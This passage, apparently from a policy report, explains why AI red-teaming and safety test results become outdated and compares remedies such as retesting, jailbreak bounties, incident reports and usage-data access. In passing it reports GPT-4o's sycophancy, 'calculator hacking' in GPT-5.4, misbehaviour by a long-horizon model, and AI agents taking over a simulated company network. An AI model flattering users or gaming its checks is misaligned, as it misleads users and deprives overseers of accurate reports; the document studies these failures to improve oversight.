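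### Changes without a new name

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, all under the same name. Anyone who relied on the 2024 system card in spring 2025 was reading about an earlier version of the model.

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions to see whether its behaviour had changed. In their first results, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from about 98% to 2%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, replied that a change in behaviour isn't the same as a loss of ability. Every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't, so neither could really do the task.

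The distinction between a model's abilities and its behaviour also matters for safety. If a model starts to answer dangerous questions that it used to refuse, users are at risk even though its abilities have not changed. A model that stops giving dangerous answers may still be able to give them.

Behaviour can change even when the developer hasn't changed the model. In September 2025, Anthropic explained that three infrastructure faults had made Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One fault sent some requests to wrongly configured servers, and in the worst hour it affected about 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Users complained, but Anthropic's own evaluations didn't detect the problem, and its privacy rules made it harder for engineers to look at the affected conversations. A similar fault in a safety filter could be more dangerous, and an outside test from the month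 before wouldn't help find it.

Williams and colleagues also tracked misbehaviour week by week while each model was in use. For a typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Only the largest changes came mainly from switching models. New system prompts and changes in what people ask may explain some of the variation within a deployment.

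Much of it may also be chance. The study covers about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 over roughly seven weeks, or about 27,000 a week. Unsafe replies about self-harm occurred at a rate of 5 per 100,000, or one or two in a typical week, so a tripling from one case to three would mean very little.

### Better attackers and open models

A test result can also go out of date because attackers get better tools. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Anyone who had tested the network only against GPT-5.6 Sol would have thought it was safe from AI agents.

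The attacks are also getting faster and cheaper. According to Zorz, GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429 to get in, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168.

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company network. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was responding to the attack, and AISI had turned off an important Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. A router misconfiguration also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. But real networks also have mistakes that experts missed, and AISI had built this one with a security company, SpecterOps, and the NCSC had helped review its design.

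The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) calls for organisations to reconsider their risks. The same argument applies to tests of AI products. AISI's seven-hour jailbreak, for example, reflects the tools experts had in 2025. An attacker assisted by a stronger AI model might now need much less time to break the same system. Testers could measure this by attacking an unchanged older model every few months with the best tools available.

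Tests of ability also go out of date quickly. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

A developer's safeguards also protect the public less once people can get the same help elsewhere. AISI compared closed models with two open ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On hacking tasks, the open models did about as well as closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

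According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, part of this comparison used 70 separate tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on these tasks. CAISI found the same match in cyber ability with its own tests, but judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities closer to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the gap depends on which abilities one compares. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, so a user wouldn't have to remove them to get that help.

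If this gap persists, a finding that a closed model's safeguards keep some hacking ability from the public may matter for only about half a year. That delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to fix their systems. The gap might also widen again, because the comparison doesn't cover the largest recent jumps, made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will match them.

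### What each remedy would catch

Developers and outsiders have several ways to keep checking a model after release. The table is a rough judgement of how well each would have worked on four of the problems above.

| Remedy | Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 | Claude's infrastructure faults | Better attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retesting at each update | Only with a test for sycophancy | Only with a very large test | Unlikely, because the model hadn't changed | Only if testers also update their attacks |
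| A standing bounty for jailbreaks | No | No | No | Yes |
| Incident reports from users | Yes, within days | Unlikely, because users rarely see it | Yes, but slowly | Only after an attack |
| Outside access to usage data | Yes, if someone looked for it | Yes | Possibly | Only if attacks are common |

Retesting is best at catching large changes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes running the same hacking tests on GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Nobody needs a huge sample to notice changes of that size. (The older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide.)

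Rare behaviours are much harder to retest. Calculator hacking rose from 11 to 35 cases per 100,000 replies. A test with 10,000 ordinary requests would have found about one case before the change and three or four after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 requests, the difference would be obvious.

Full red-teaming at every update isn't realistic either. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o about every ten weeks, so a campaign as long as the original one would have ended after the version it started with had been replaced. A short outside test at each update, with a longer campaign once or twice a year, would be more practical. Developers could also run a small set of tests on the live product every day, even when they haven't changed anything, to look for infrastructure faults.

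Standing bounties cope better with attackers who improve, because bounty hunters can use the same new tools. But they look for what the bounty pays for, and a jailbreak bounty doesn't pay anyone for reporting that a chatbot has become too flattering.

Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but only after they have happened. A developer can limit the harm by starting with a small group of users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for very long tasks misbehaved during limited internal use, in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions. It reports that improvements on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Red-teaming needs this kind of link between tests and later behaviour, but OpenAI doesn't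 give rates of misbehaviour before and after the changes, so outsiders can't tell how strong the link is.

Outside access to usage data would do the most to show whether red-team results predict behaviour after release. A red-teamer who finds a new failure could write instructions for an AI grader. The developer could then run the grader on a random sample of real conversations and publish the count, so outsiders wouldn't need to read private conversations. OpenAI already does something similar for its own 20 categories and reports only totals. An institute such as AISI could check that the sample was random.

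Developers could also publish their forecasts in the system card, then the real rates a few weeks after release, as Williams and colleagues suggest. Neither step would reveal much about attacks too rare to appear in a random sample. For more common failures, a few dozen such comparisons from several companies would give readers a much better idea of what a red-team success rate of 5% means for ordinary users.
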